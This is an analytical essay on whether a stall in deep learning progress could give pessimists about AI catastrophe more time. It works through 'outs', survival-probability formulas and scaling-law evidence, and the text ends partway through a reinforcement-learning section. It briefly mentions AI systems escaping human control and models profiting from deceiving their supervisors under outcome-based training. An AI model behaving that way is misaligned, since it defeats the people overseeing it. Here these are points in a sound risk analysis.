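# A deep learning plateau as a source of time against AI catastrophe

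## What an out is, and what a plateau would have to do

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer builds a large network of adjustable numbers and trains it on examples until it performs a task well, rather than writing rules by hand. Systems built this way have improved quickly for more than a decade, and some people who follow the field think the improvement will end in catastrophe for humanity. A plateau in deep learning would be a period of years in which the most capable systems hardly improve. Some of the people who expect catastrophe count such a plateau among the few ways things could still go well, because it would give them time to prepare without anyone having to agree to stop AI development. They call such a development an "out".

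### Outs

The term comes from card games. In poker, an out is an unseen card that would turn a losing hand into one likely to win. Suppose a Texas hold 'em player holds a king and a nine. The table has a king, a nine, a five and a two, with one card still to come, and the player believes that only a full house (three cards of one rank and two of another) will win. Two kings and two nines remain unseen, so the player has four outs. The player has seen six of the 52 cards, so the chance that the next card is an out is 4/46, or 8.7%. A poker player can fold at those odds and save some money, but a player who cannot fold should make whatever choices would win if a king or a nine came, since the other 42 cards lose in any case.

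Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, applied the idea to AI risk. He was answering an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which proposed "death with dignity" as the attitude to take towards nearly hopeless odds. Ladish took the phrase "play to your outs" from the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. A Magic player who is far behind does better to think about which cards might still come, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, and to plan for one of those cases even if it is unlikely. Trying to limit the damage is tempting but almost always fails.

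A plateau is like an opponent failing to draw the card they need. People who hope for a plateau cannot cause one, and their preparations only affect how much it would help if it happened.

Readers objected to the comparison in the comments. Joe Collman noted that card players know their outs, but people facing a real danger do not. What they take for an out may not be one, he said, and the outs they can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Another reader observed that if the out is that the next few turns go less badly than expected, playing for it will almost always do worse than ordinary sensible play. A plateau is close to being an out of this kind. Ladish conceded that real outs are hard to find, and he counted looking for them as part of the strategy, including looking for ways of governing AI that "might give us more time". He also expected any workable plan to need several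 things to go right, so extra time would be only one of them.

### Why pessimists think they are losing

A pessimist here is someone who thinks catastrophe from advanced AI is more likely than not on the present course. That probability is well above the typical estimate in the field when Ladish wrote. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) put the median estimate of surveyed machine-learning researchers at a 5–10% chance that AI destroys humanity.

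Pessimists argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to make AI safe, so systems that could overpower human control will arrive before anyone knows how to give them acceptable aims (the problem researchers call alignment). In a passage Grace quotes, Yudkowsky describes the task as having a time limit, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. There is some evidence for a gap between capabilities and safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave once people use it. Safeguards are improving, but users can still sometimes get round them by rephrasing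 a request. The same report judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control, though they were improving in the relevant areas. It gives much less support to the claim that this gap would lead to catastrophe, and its contributors disagree with one another. Anyone who accepts that claim has a reason to want capabilities to grow more slowly while safety work continues.

### How the systems improve, and what could stop them

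Developers train a leading model in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, they run a huge amount of text and other data through the network, which predicts each next word. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Scaling means training larger networks with more data and computing power. Researchers found that performance rises fairly predictably as these three grow, and they call the pattern a scaling law. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that since 2010 the number of parameters has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, training data by 2.6, and computing power by more than four. A fourfold yearly increase compounds to about a thousandfold in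 five years. Despite the name, a scaling law is only a regularity in past data, as the OECD paper makes clear, and it is not guaranteed to hold at larger scales.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by reward. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. RL became a main source of gains after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024. These models also use extra computing power to work through a problem in steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This complicates hopes for a plateau, because one source of progress can take over as another weakens,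 and progress would stall only if all of them stopped producing gains at about the same time.

People who expect a plateau usually give one of three causes. The first is diminishing returns, where each gain costs more than the last until developers can't raise the money or no longer think it's worth spending. Hobbs and colleagues note that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times the computing power of its predecessor.

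Data could also run out. People have written a limited amount of text worth training on, and RL needs problems with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics but scarce in most other areas.

The remaining candidate is the architecture, the basic design of the network. Most leading models use one called the transformer. No matter how large developers make it, the transformer may be unable to support some ability that a dangerous system would need, such as learning new skills after training.

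### Ceiling, stall and slowdown

"Plateau" can suggest several different futures, and a pessimist would value them very differently. A permanent ceiling is a limit that AI capability never passes. A stall is a period of years in which the most capable systems hardly improve, after which progress resumes. In a slowdown, progress continues at a clearly lower rate than before. From here on, "plateau" means a stall.

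Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a stall from a slowdown. Their four scenarios for 2030 include "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows", and they assign no probabilities because they find the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four. They compare a stall to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply above that speed. That limit has now held for over sixty years, so the example fits a permanent ceiling at least as well. They compare a slowdown to the history of antibiotics, which were discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then less often as existing methods used up the easy finds. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate group for a halt.

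The OECD paper measures capability by the length of the tasks a system completes more than half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 manage programming tasks of about four hours. If it slows, with each doubling of task length taking 30% longer than before, they manage tasks of about two days. In mathematics the figures are three hours and 17 days. The paper used information up to October 2025 and its capability levels are now dated, but the contrast still holds, and systems can improve a great deal during a slowdown.

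Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are eight doublings away and each doubling takes six months, so they arrive in four years. If every doubling takes 30% longer, they arrive about 14 months later. A three-year stall along the way delays them by three years. A permanent ceiling helps only if it is below the dangerous level, in which case it keeps dangerous systems from ever arriving, without further action by anyone. That is the best of the three outcomes, but also by far the boldest prediction.

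### Time that arrives and time that people choose

People can also stop progress. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this in their stall scenario, which could result from technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. The cause may matter a great deal when judging what the delay is worth, though it hardly matters for measuring capability in 2030.

A chosen delay is time gained because developers or governments decided to hold back. Grace lists technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic engineering. Early researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) organised a moratorium on their own work and followed it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. They had to agree on what was dangerous, what to forbid and under what conditions work could continue.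 A chosen delay comes with institutions and a purpose. Grace also describes halting a category of work until strong confidence in its safety is possible, and such a halt ends when somebody has solved the safety problem.

An unchosen delay is time gained because progress ran into limits. It doesn't require anyone to agree on the danger beforehand, but no institution oversees it, and developers work as hard as they can to end it. When they succeed, progress resumes regardless of the state of safety research.

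A technical obstacle has an advantage over an agreement, because it stops reckless developers as well as careful ones and needs no inspectors. An agreement binds only those who join and comply, and Yudkowsky objects that when the leading developers hold back, weaker ones catch up. But the advantage is incomplete, because chip-makers can keep building computers while AI methods stall. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows a jump once a new method can use it.

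Much of Grace's case for buying time does not depend on where the time comes from. Safety research proceeds at some rate every year. Relations between states change, sometimes for the better. One year of delay gives humanity eight billion person-years, only a tiny part of which has to go to something useful. But her point about public opinion applies poorly to a plateau. She suggests that a single year might be enough to persuade people to accept more delay. The public would already be worried at the start of a year won by agreement, but if the year came because AI stopped improving, the same people may decide there was little to worry about.

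### Three conditions

For a stall to be an out, it must come before AI reaches the dangerous level, it must last long enough, and people must use the time. All three must happen, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, a stall would be an out one time in eight.

The condition on timing is hard to check because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. A stall that begins above it leaves the danger in place. A stall that begins far below it is less useful if safety work goes better on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. Grace reports that argument and thinks it could go either way. If it is right, the most useful stall would begin just below the dangerous level, where a slight delay could make it too late.

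How long a plateau would need to last depends on how much work remains. A plateau is harder to plan around than a five-year moratorium, because researchers in the middle of one cannot tell whether it will last two more years or ten. They may also take a year or more to notice that it has begun.

Using the time means working on whatever closes the gap, such as alignment research, better tests, or rules and bodies able to enforce them. Grace remarks that doom after a couple of years of random events is better than doom today, and most people would agree, but delay alone does not prevent doom. It can even increase the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses at a given level of capability. Let *w* be the risk per month of keeping a system at that level and *δ* the length of the pause in months. If computing power does not grow in the meantime and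 no one learns anything from the pause, total risk rises by Δ*H* = *δw*. At an invented risk of 0.1% a month, two wasted years add about 2.4 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to a stall, since existing systems stay in use then too.

When computing power is growing, the answer depends on when the pause starts. In the paper's worked example, a pause that starts before about month 13 lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory catches up afterwards and so spends less time exposed on the way. This result assumes that the danger of moving fast rises only in proportion to the speed, which a pessimist who fears a sudden jump after a stall has little reason to accept.

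## Probability arguments: how much weight to give a plateau

Even a stall that met all three conditions might add little to the overall chance of survival, because it might be very unlikely or because humanity might have survived without it. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk from AI using a method that counts a plateau separately. They treat the plateau as a permanent ceiling, so their figures need some adjustment before they apply to a temporary stall.

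### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two main ways. The first is false if there is a technical plateau, where scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten human survival, or a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. The second is false if there is alignment, where the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity, or oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a reason.

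The method treats these as four layers of protection, each with holes in it, and humanity is lost only if all four fail. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each judged on the supposition that the layers before it have failed. Then

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

If each of the four layers has an even chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The estimate for each layer has to assume that the earlier layers have failed. For example, the relevant chance of a ban is the chance in a world where dangerous AI is technically possible and developers are making progress towards it.

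Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to the technical plateau. First, once AI systems reach roughly human ability, people can use them to improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next, so a barrier would have to stop progress before that point or hold against much faster research. Second, a barrier slightly above human ability might be too high to help, because millions of human-level systems in control of much of the economy and many weapons could destroy humanity even if none of them were superintelligent. Third, scaling laws had predicted many of the gains in language models, and larger models had picked up new abilities, which suggested that human-level systems were not far off. The studies they cite for this third challenge date from 2020 and 2022.

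Cappelen and colleagues also consider three defenses of the technical plateau. Intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case "more intelligent than humans" may have no clear meaning. Perhaps, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues, making language models larger will never give them the ability to plan. Or human text may run out, and machine-written text may prove a poor substitute. They answer that limits on planning and data may matter more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. A barrier counts as a layer only if it holds for their full time frame of a few thousand years.

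This is a good answer to the claim that there is a permanent ceiling, but it does not weaken the case for a temporary stall. A data shortage that researchers overcome after ten years would offer no protection over millennia. It would still delay progress by ten years, and many pessimists hope only for a delay of that kind.

### The table without the plateau

Cappelen and colleagues work through the estimates of several imaginary characters to show how much the result depends on the inputs. The "alignment fan", for example, has most faith in alignment, and the "cultural plateau fan" in a ban. The right-hand column below leaves out the technical plateau by dividing each of their risk figures by 1 − *t*.

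| Character | Chance of a technical plateau | Risk with all four layers | Risk without the technical plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The pessimist and the alignment fan both give a technical plateau a 10% chance, but it lowers the pessimist's estimate of the risk by 7.3 percentage points and the alignment fan's by only 2.4, because the alignment fan thinks humanity would probably have survived without it. The plateau makes a bigger difference for people who are less confident in the other layers. The pessimist still expects destruction, even with a 10% chance of a plateau that lasts for thousands of years.

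This scheme has no row or column for a ten-year stall. A stall counts as a failure of the technical plateau layer because progress resumes, so any benefit has to come from better chances in the later layers. Suppose the pessimist, who gives each of those three layers a 10% chance of success, thinks a stall would raise each chance to 15%. The risk in futures with a stall would then be 0.85³, or 61.4%, instead of 72.9%. But a stall could raise some of these chances and lower others. Cappelen and colleagues think that alarming accidents are among the most plausible routes to a ban, and a stall would postpone the accidents that only more powerful systems could cause. If the chance of a ban fell to 5% while the chances for alignment and oversight rose to 15%, the risk would be 68.6%, and more than half of the benefit would be lost.

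### A formula for a temporary stall

A simpler calculation handles the stall directly. Let *p* be the chance of a stall that begins before AI reaches the dangerous level and lasts at least some stated time, such as ten years. Let *s*₀ be humanity's chance of survival if no such stall happens, and *s*₁ its chance if one does. Then

survival = (1 − *p*)·*s*₀ + *p*·*s*₁.

The conditions on the plateau's timing and length are part of *p*. Whether people use the time well, and whether it is enough for the work, is part of *s*₁.

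A pessimist might, for illustration, put *p* at 15%, *s*₀ at 5% and *s*₁ at 15%. Futures without a stall then contribute 0.85 × 5%, or 4.25 percentage points, and futures with one contribute 0.15 × 15%, or 2.25 points. The total is 6.5%, and about 35% of it comes from futures with a stall, although a stall has only a 15% chance of happening.

That 35% is larger than the share of the survival probability that the stall adds, because humanity would have survived some of those futures anyway. Without any chance of a stall, the total probability of survival would be 5%. The chance of a stall adds *p*(*s*₁ − *s*₀), or 1.5 points, which is a little under a quarter of the 6.5% total.

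If people waste the time a stall gives them, *s*₁ equals *s*₀ and the total chance of survival is 5%, the same as if no stall were possible. A stall still occurs in 15% of the surviving futures, and a historian in one of them might well wrongly credit the stall for that survival. A stall could also do harm, through an overhang of computing power or by making the public complacent. If that lowers *s*₁ to 3%, the total drops to 4.7%.

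The formula also helps explain why pessimists in particular talk about plateaus. Suppose a stall would add ten points to the chance of survival. If someone puts that chance at 1% without a stall, two-thirds of the futures in which we survive contain a stall, compared with 17% if they put it at 60%. The possibility of a stall adds 1.5 points to the overall chance in both cases, but it makes up more of the pessimist's hope because the pessimist sees few other ways to survive.

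Time might instead multiply the odds of survival (the ratio of the chance of surviving to the chance of not surviving) rather than add a fixed number of points. If a stall triples the odds, it raises a pessimist's 5% chance to 13.6% and a moderate's 50% chance to 75%. With *p* at 15%, the possibility of a stall then adds 1.3 points for the pessimist and 3.8 for the moderate. On this assumption, the moderate has more to gain from a stall than the pessimist does. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

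The same calculation can include a permanent ceiling, which raises the chance of survival far more than a stall of equal probability. Suppose the pessimist adds a 2% chance of a ceiling below the dangerous level, where humanity would certainly survive the threat from AI. This adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of survival, more than the 15% chance of a ten-year stall adds. Someone who argues that a stall is likely but then counts the benefits of a ceiling will greatly overestimate the chance of survival.

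### Preparing for a stall and causing one

Someone who accepts the illustrative numbers could try to raise any of the three inputs. Adding one point to *s*₀ raises the total by 0.85 points, while adding one point to *s*₁ raises it by 0.15. Work that helps only if a stall happens must be nearly six times as effective as work that helps only without a stall to raise the total by the same amount. It would need to be 2.3 times as effective if *p* were 30%, and 19 times as effective if *p* were 5%.

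Much safety work does not require this choice. Better methods for finding out what happens inside a model would help with or without a stall, and work that adds a point to both *s*₀ and *s*₁ adds a full point to the total whatever *p* is. Preparation specifically for a stall is a smaller category that includes research programmes that need ten years to produce anything and funding that would survive a collapse in AI investment. Some of it may meet the six-to-one threshold, since hardly anyone has done it and the easiest steps are still available.

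Raising *p* is much harder. Each extra point would add 0.1 points to the total, which is not negligible, but safety researchers control none of the likely causes of a stall, and persuading one company to give up would not stop the others. Campaigners might persuade investors to withdraw, but the delay would then be at least partly chosen. Cappelen and colleagues likewise leave open whether a halt caused by lack of funding and by norms among researchers is technical or cultural.

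In a 2021 online chat, Yudkowsky proposed a modest way to gain time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, published the chat as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He argued that AI researchers gain status and higher salaries by publishing, and that every publication shortens the time left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wanted laboratories to let people keep discoveries private and still earn promotion for them. This might slow progress, but it would not stall it.

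In practice, a stall differs from a ceiling because researchers can use a stall to prepare for more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a technical plateau "requires very little of us" to avoid doom. If extremely powerful AI is impossible, safety researchers should turn to smaller harms, such as misinformation. If they did the same during a stall, they would abandon the research that makes the extra time valuable.

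### Comfortable improbabilities and unknown miracles

In "Death with Dignity" (2022), the essay Ladish was answering, Yudkowsky warned against planning as if some "comfortable improbability" were true. Hoping for a plateau can easily encourage this. A person who thinks the likely future is hopeless may reason that they lose nothing by making an optimistic assumption, since everyone dies if it is false, and from then on make all their plans as if it were true. Yudkowsky asked people instead to go on "mentally living in the world you think is reality", as Ladish quotes him.

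Planning around an unlikely assumption becomes less reasonable with each further assumption. One of Ladish's readers recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. Suppose someone assumes that deep learning stalls (a 15% chance), that the stall lasts two decades (30%, given a stall), and that governments spend those decades well (20%, given the first two). None of these assumptions is absurd, but the person is now planning for a world with a probability of 0.9%.

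The essay was also about motivation. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary by another writer, explains that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. Yudkowsky's remedy was to measure progress in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, a rise from 5% to 6.5%, the gain from the stall in the example above, is as large as a rise from 50% to 57%. Log odds rank a single person's options the same way as probabilities, but they make small improvements to a very low chance easier to take seriously.

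He was more open to the idea of an out in the 2021 chat. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way through it by hard work alone. But he thought people could still hope for a miracle, meaning a good development that violated his model of the world, and could try to prepare for it without knowing what it would be. He thought such preparation would look much like trying to improve the current situation. For example, he wanted to start immediately on building the capacity for trustworthy people to run large machine-learning projects in secret, because he thought almost any miracle would require it and it did not exist. Even a miracle in alignment would take time, because somebody would still have to do the work.

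A stall would probably count as a miracle in this sense. Yudkowsky told the group that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed to begin generalising and how fast such systems improved with more computing power. If that improvement ended, his model would be wrong in a good way. But he was mostly waiting for an idea that made alignment possible, and a stall would provide only time. When someone suggested slowing research through public fear, he replied, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also thought most existing alignment research was aimed at the wrong problems, which would make more years of it nearly useless. In the formula's terms, he doubted that *s*₁ would be much higher than *s*₀.

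Other passages point towards a higher *s*₁. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he did not consider any of the difficulties he listed impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He mentioned a simple neural network component that works far better than the complicated one it replaced, but that researchers took decades to discover and adopt. Alignment may have similarly simple solutions that nobody has had time to find. A stall provides a few of the hundred years but no retries with dangerous systems, because no such systems exist during the stall, and Yudkowsky expects the first failure with one to leave no chance to try again.

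He granted that even a delay with no plan has some value. In his preface to the published chat, he wrote that it is better for the world to end a year later than immediately, and added, "Maybe the horse will sing." The line comes from an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing. The man reasons that within the year the king might die, he himself might die, or the horse might learn.

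### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagrees with Yudkowsky about the starting odds. He argues that "success without dignity" is possible, and would give humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

Karnofsky's case rests on several things that could go right. AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align. Developers might train some systems to make the strongest case they can that other systems are dangerous. Companies might test their products hard because they fear lawsuits, without thinking about extinction. If well-behaved systems then greatly outnumbered the others, they could do safety research and help contain the rest. Karnofsky expects all of this to be messy, and compares it to a mosquito net with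 holes, which may still keep a person from catching malaria.

He also describes the view, which he does not share, that humanity is lost without a miracle, so almost nothing matters except buying time for one and supporting brilliant people who might produce it. He thinks many useful measures depend on other things, such as clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. If he is right, *s*₀ is higher than pessimists think and easier to raise, which weakens the case for work that pays off only in a stall. It does not weaken the case for wanting a stall, because a person in the middle of the range may gain more from extra time than a pessimist, as in the example of tripled odds.

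One of Karnofsky's reasons for optimism has weakened. When he wrote, the leading models had received a great deal of pre-training and very little reinforcement learning, and he thought this favourable because it gave a model few chances to profit from deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that developers would come to rely more on training that rewards outcomes and that this would make matters worse. They have since done so, which lowers *s*₀ by his own criteria but does not affect most of his other reasons.

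### Whether planning for a stall is the same mistake

Preparing in case a stall happens is different from planning as if it will. For example, a research group might have to choose between a two-year project that adds one percentage point to the chance of survival whether or not there is a stall, and a ten-year project that adds four points if there is a stall and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a stall is 15%, the ten-year project adds an expected 0.6 points, so the group should choose the two-year project. If its members make the error Yudkowsky describes and assume a stall, they will compare one point with four and choose the ten-year project, which lowers their expected gain by 0.4 points.

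Now suppose the ten-year project would add eight points. Its expected value is then 1.2 points, and the group should choose it even though it believes a stall probably won't happen. This doesn't require assuming a stall, just as buying fire insurance doesn't require assuming the house will burn down.

Acting as if a stall were coming is correct in one situation, when nothing a person can do would change *s*₀. Their effort can then help only in futures with a stall, so they should choose whatever works best there. Some pessimists come close to believing this about themselves. Ladish defended a related idea when he separated comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. But a stall is not one of those things in the worked example, where 65% of the surviving futures contain none. The argument needs *s*₀ to be beyond anyone's influence, as well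 as low, and Karnofsky's list of ordinary measures is a serious reason to doubt that nobody can influence it.

The error can also lead people to put less effort into regulation, or into safeguards for the systems of the next two years, because they expect a stall to arrive in time. That work matters most in the 85% of futures without a stall. A pessimist can guard against this by writing down *p* before making plans, then checking that *p* justifies the share of effort devoted to the stall.

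### Counting the stall twice

Pessimists often give a single figure for the chance of survival. A possible stall is a reason to add to that figure only if it doesn't already allow for one. If someone means that humanity has a 5% chance all things considered, then 5% is the total in the formula, not *s*₀. With *p* and *s*₁ both at 15%, as before, *s*₀ is about 3.2%. Futures with a stall then account for 45% of the chance of survival, but that is no reason to raise the 5%.

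If the person's 5% applies only to the case where AI keeps advancing, it is *s*₀, and allowing for the stall does raise the total to 6.5%. Many published estimates can be read either way. The phrase "on the present course" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody changes policy or that progress continues at its present rate.

Some pessimists' timelines suggest that they have already allowed for long delays. In a quote in the introduction to the MIRI chat, Nate Soares, also of the institute, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. That left about 15% for a wait of nearly fifty years or more. This isn't an estimate of *p*, because it would also cover bans, wars and slow but steady progress. But anyone who bases a risk estimate on such a timeline has already counted some futures in which AI comes late. Yudkowsky has also allowed for rescues. In a written exchange, the researcher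 Richard Ngo asked him for the probability that what Yudkowsky calls a miracle would save humanity. He put it below 10% and said that this had a lot to do with how unprepared people seemed to be to take advantage of one, so for him a good part of the problem lies in *s*₁.

The formula also limits what a pessimist can consistently believe. Because survival through a stall is part of survival overall, *s*₁ can't be larger than the overall chance of survival divided by *p*. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival overall and a stall a 15% chance of happening can put *s*₁ no higher than 33%. If the overall chance is 1%, the limit is 6.7%. Someone nearly certain of doom must therefore think either that a stall is very unlikely or that it would hardly help, and can't also call it a promising way to avoid catastrophe.

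New evidence, however, can justify changing the total. If the person with a total of 5% learned something that raised *p* from 15% to 25% without changing *s*₀ or *s*₁, the total should rise to 6.2%.

### What the arithmetic cannot supply

These calculations give no information about whether AI progress will stall. Their results vary widely across the range of inputs that reasonable people might defend. The table below gives the total chance of survival when *s*₀ is 5%.

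| Chance of a stall (*p*) | *s*₁ = 3% | *s*₁ = 5% | *s*₁ = 15% | *s*₁ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 15% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% |

At one extreme a stall more than doubles the chance of survival, and at the other it slightly lowers it. Cappelen and colleagues also get a wide range from their four layers. They describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, which puts the chance of destruction between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 31.6%.) They conclude only that dismissing the risk altogether takes unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. That seems right, but it doesn't help in choosing between 32% and 81%.

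The starting figure *s*₀ is as uncertain as the others. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that "Death with Dignity" persuaded people largely because they defer to its author, since it offered few substantial arguments for near-certain doom, though a later essay did offer them. Readers who adopt a 5% or 1% chance of survival from someone they trust don't learn how that person arrived at it, so they can't tell whether it already accounts for a possible stall.

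Evidence about *p* has to come from the technology's measured progress and from earlier periods when AI disappointed its supporters, while evidence about *s*₁ has to come from how much work remains and what people do when given time. A larger *p* improves the result only if *s*₁ is higher than *s*₀, so whether a pessimist should welcome a stall depends on that comparison.

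## Scaling experiments and resource counts: data, compute and money

The most direct argument for a plateau starts from the resources AI development uses. Computing power ("compute"), training data and spending have all more than doubled every year, and none of them can do so indefinitely. The argument requires estimates of how much improvement each extra unit of a resource brings and how much of that resource is left, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

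### What more computing power buys

During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5% at a loss of 3, and about 22% at a loss of 1.5.

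Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With enough data and the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05,

where *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant. An exponent of 0.05 makes improvement expensive. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. To halve the loss, compute has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰, or about a million. At fourfold growth a year, that takes ten years.

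Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, but they pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into a formula and separated the effect of data from the effect of model size:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models and concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the extra compute into size.

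The fit itself contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, 0.081 comes from the model's size and 0.075 from its data. Because of the floor, no amount of compute could halve this loss. A hundred times the compute, split evenly between size and data, would reduce it to 1.89. An infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would also reach 1.89 but could not improve further without more data, which is why a shortage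 of data matters so much to people who expect a plateau.

It is uncertain how much Chinchilla's data penalty matters, because the original constants make it nearly twice as large as the corrected ones do. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits whose slopes differ between regimes, and it does not support extrapolating them over many further orders of magnitude in either direction.

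### Lower loss and greater ability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but pessimists worry about what a system can do, which can change very differently. Loss is an average over tokens, most of which any good model predicts easily, so the few tokens that decide whether a proof is correct hardly affect it. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If its error rate halves, it completes the task 61% of the time.

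Evidence for such a difference comes from a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the time horizons of OpenAI's models with the compute the company used for research and training, and the two grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. Tenfold more compute went with roughly tenfold longer tasks, but under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues it would have reduced the loss by only 11%, so someone who looked only at the loss would have thought the technology was close to its limit. Better algorithms also contributed to the longer tasks.

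Conversely, loss might keep falling without the model gaining some ability that a dangerous system would need.

"Diminishing returns" covers several relationships, and only some of them lead to a stall. The futurist Ramez Naam ranked them in a 2026 essay. In a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as much input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as much. In a logarithmic relationship, each tenfold increase in input adds the same number of points. Returns that shrink with every tenfold increase are weaker still, and they may eventually hit a ceiling.

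As long as inputs grow by a constant factor each year, a power law yields a steady percentage gain and a logarithmic relationship yields a steady gain in points. Progress stops only if returns hit a ceiling or inputs stop growing.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since pre-training is no longer the only source of gains, a stall would require reinforcement learning to give out as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time to find out how RL gains depend on compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers. The results fitted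 an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R* is the share of correct answers after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute that yields half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* at 2, close to the value for the researchers' best recipe in one set of runs, a developer gets 90% of the gain by using three times *C*mid and 99% by using ten times. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The best recipe's ceiling for this model was 61% correct.

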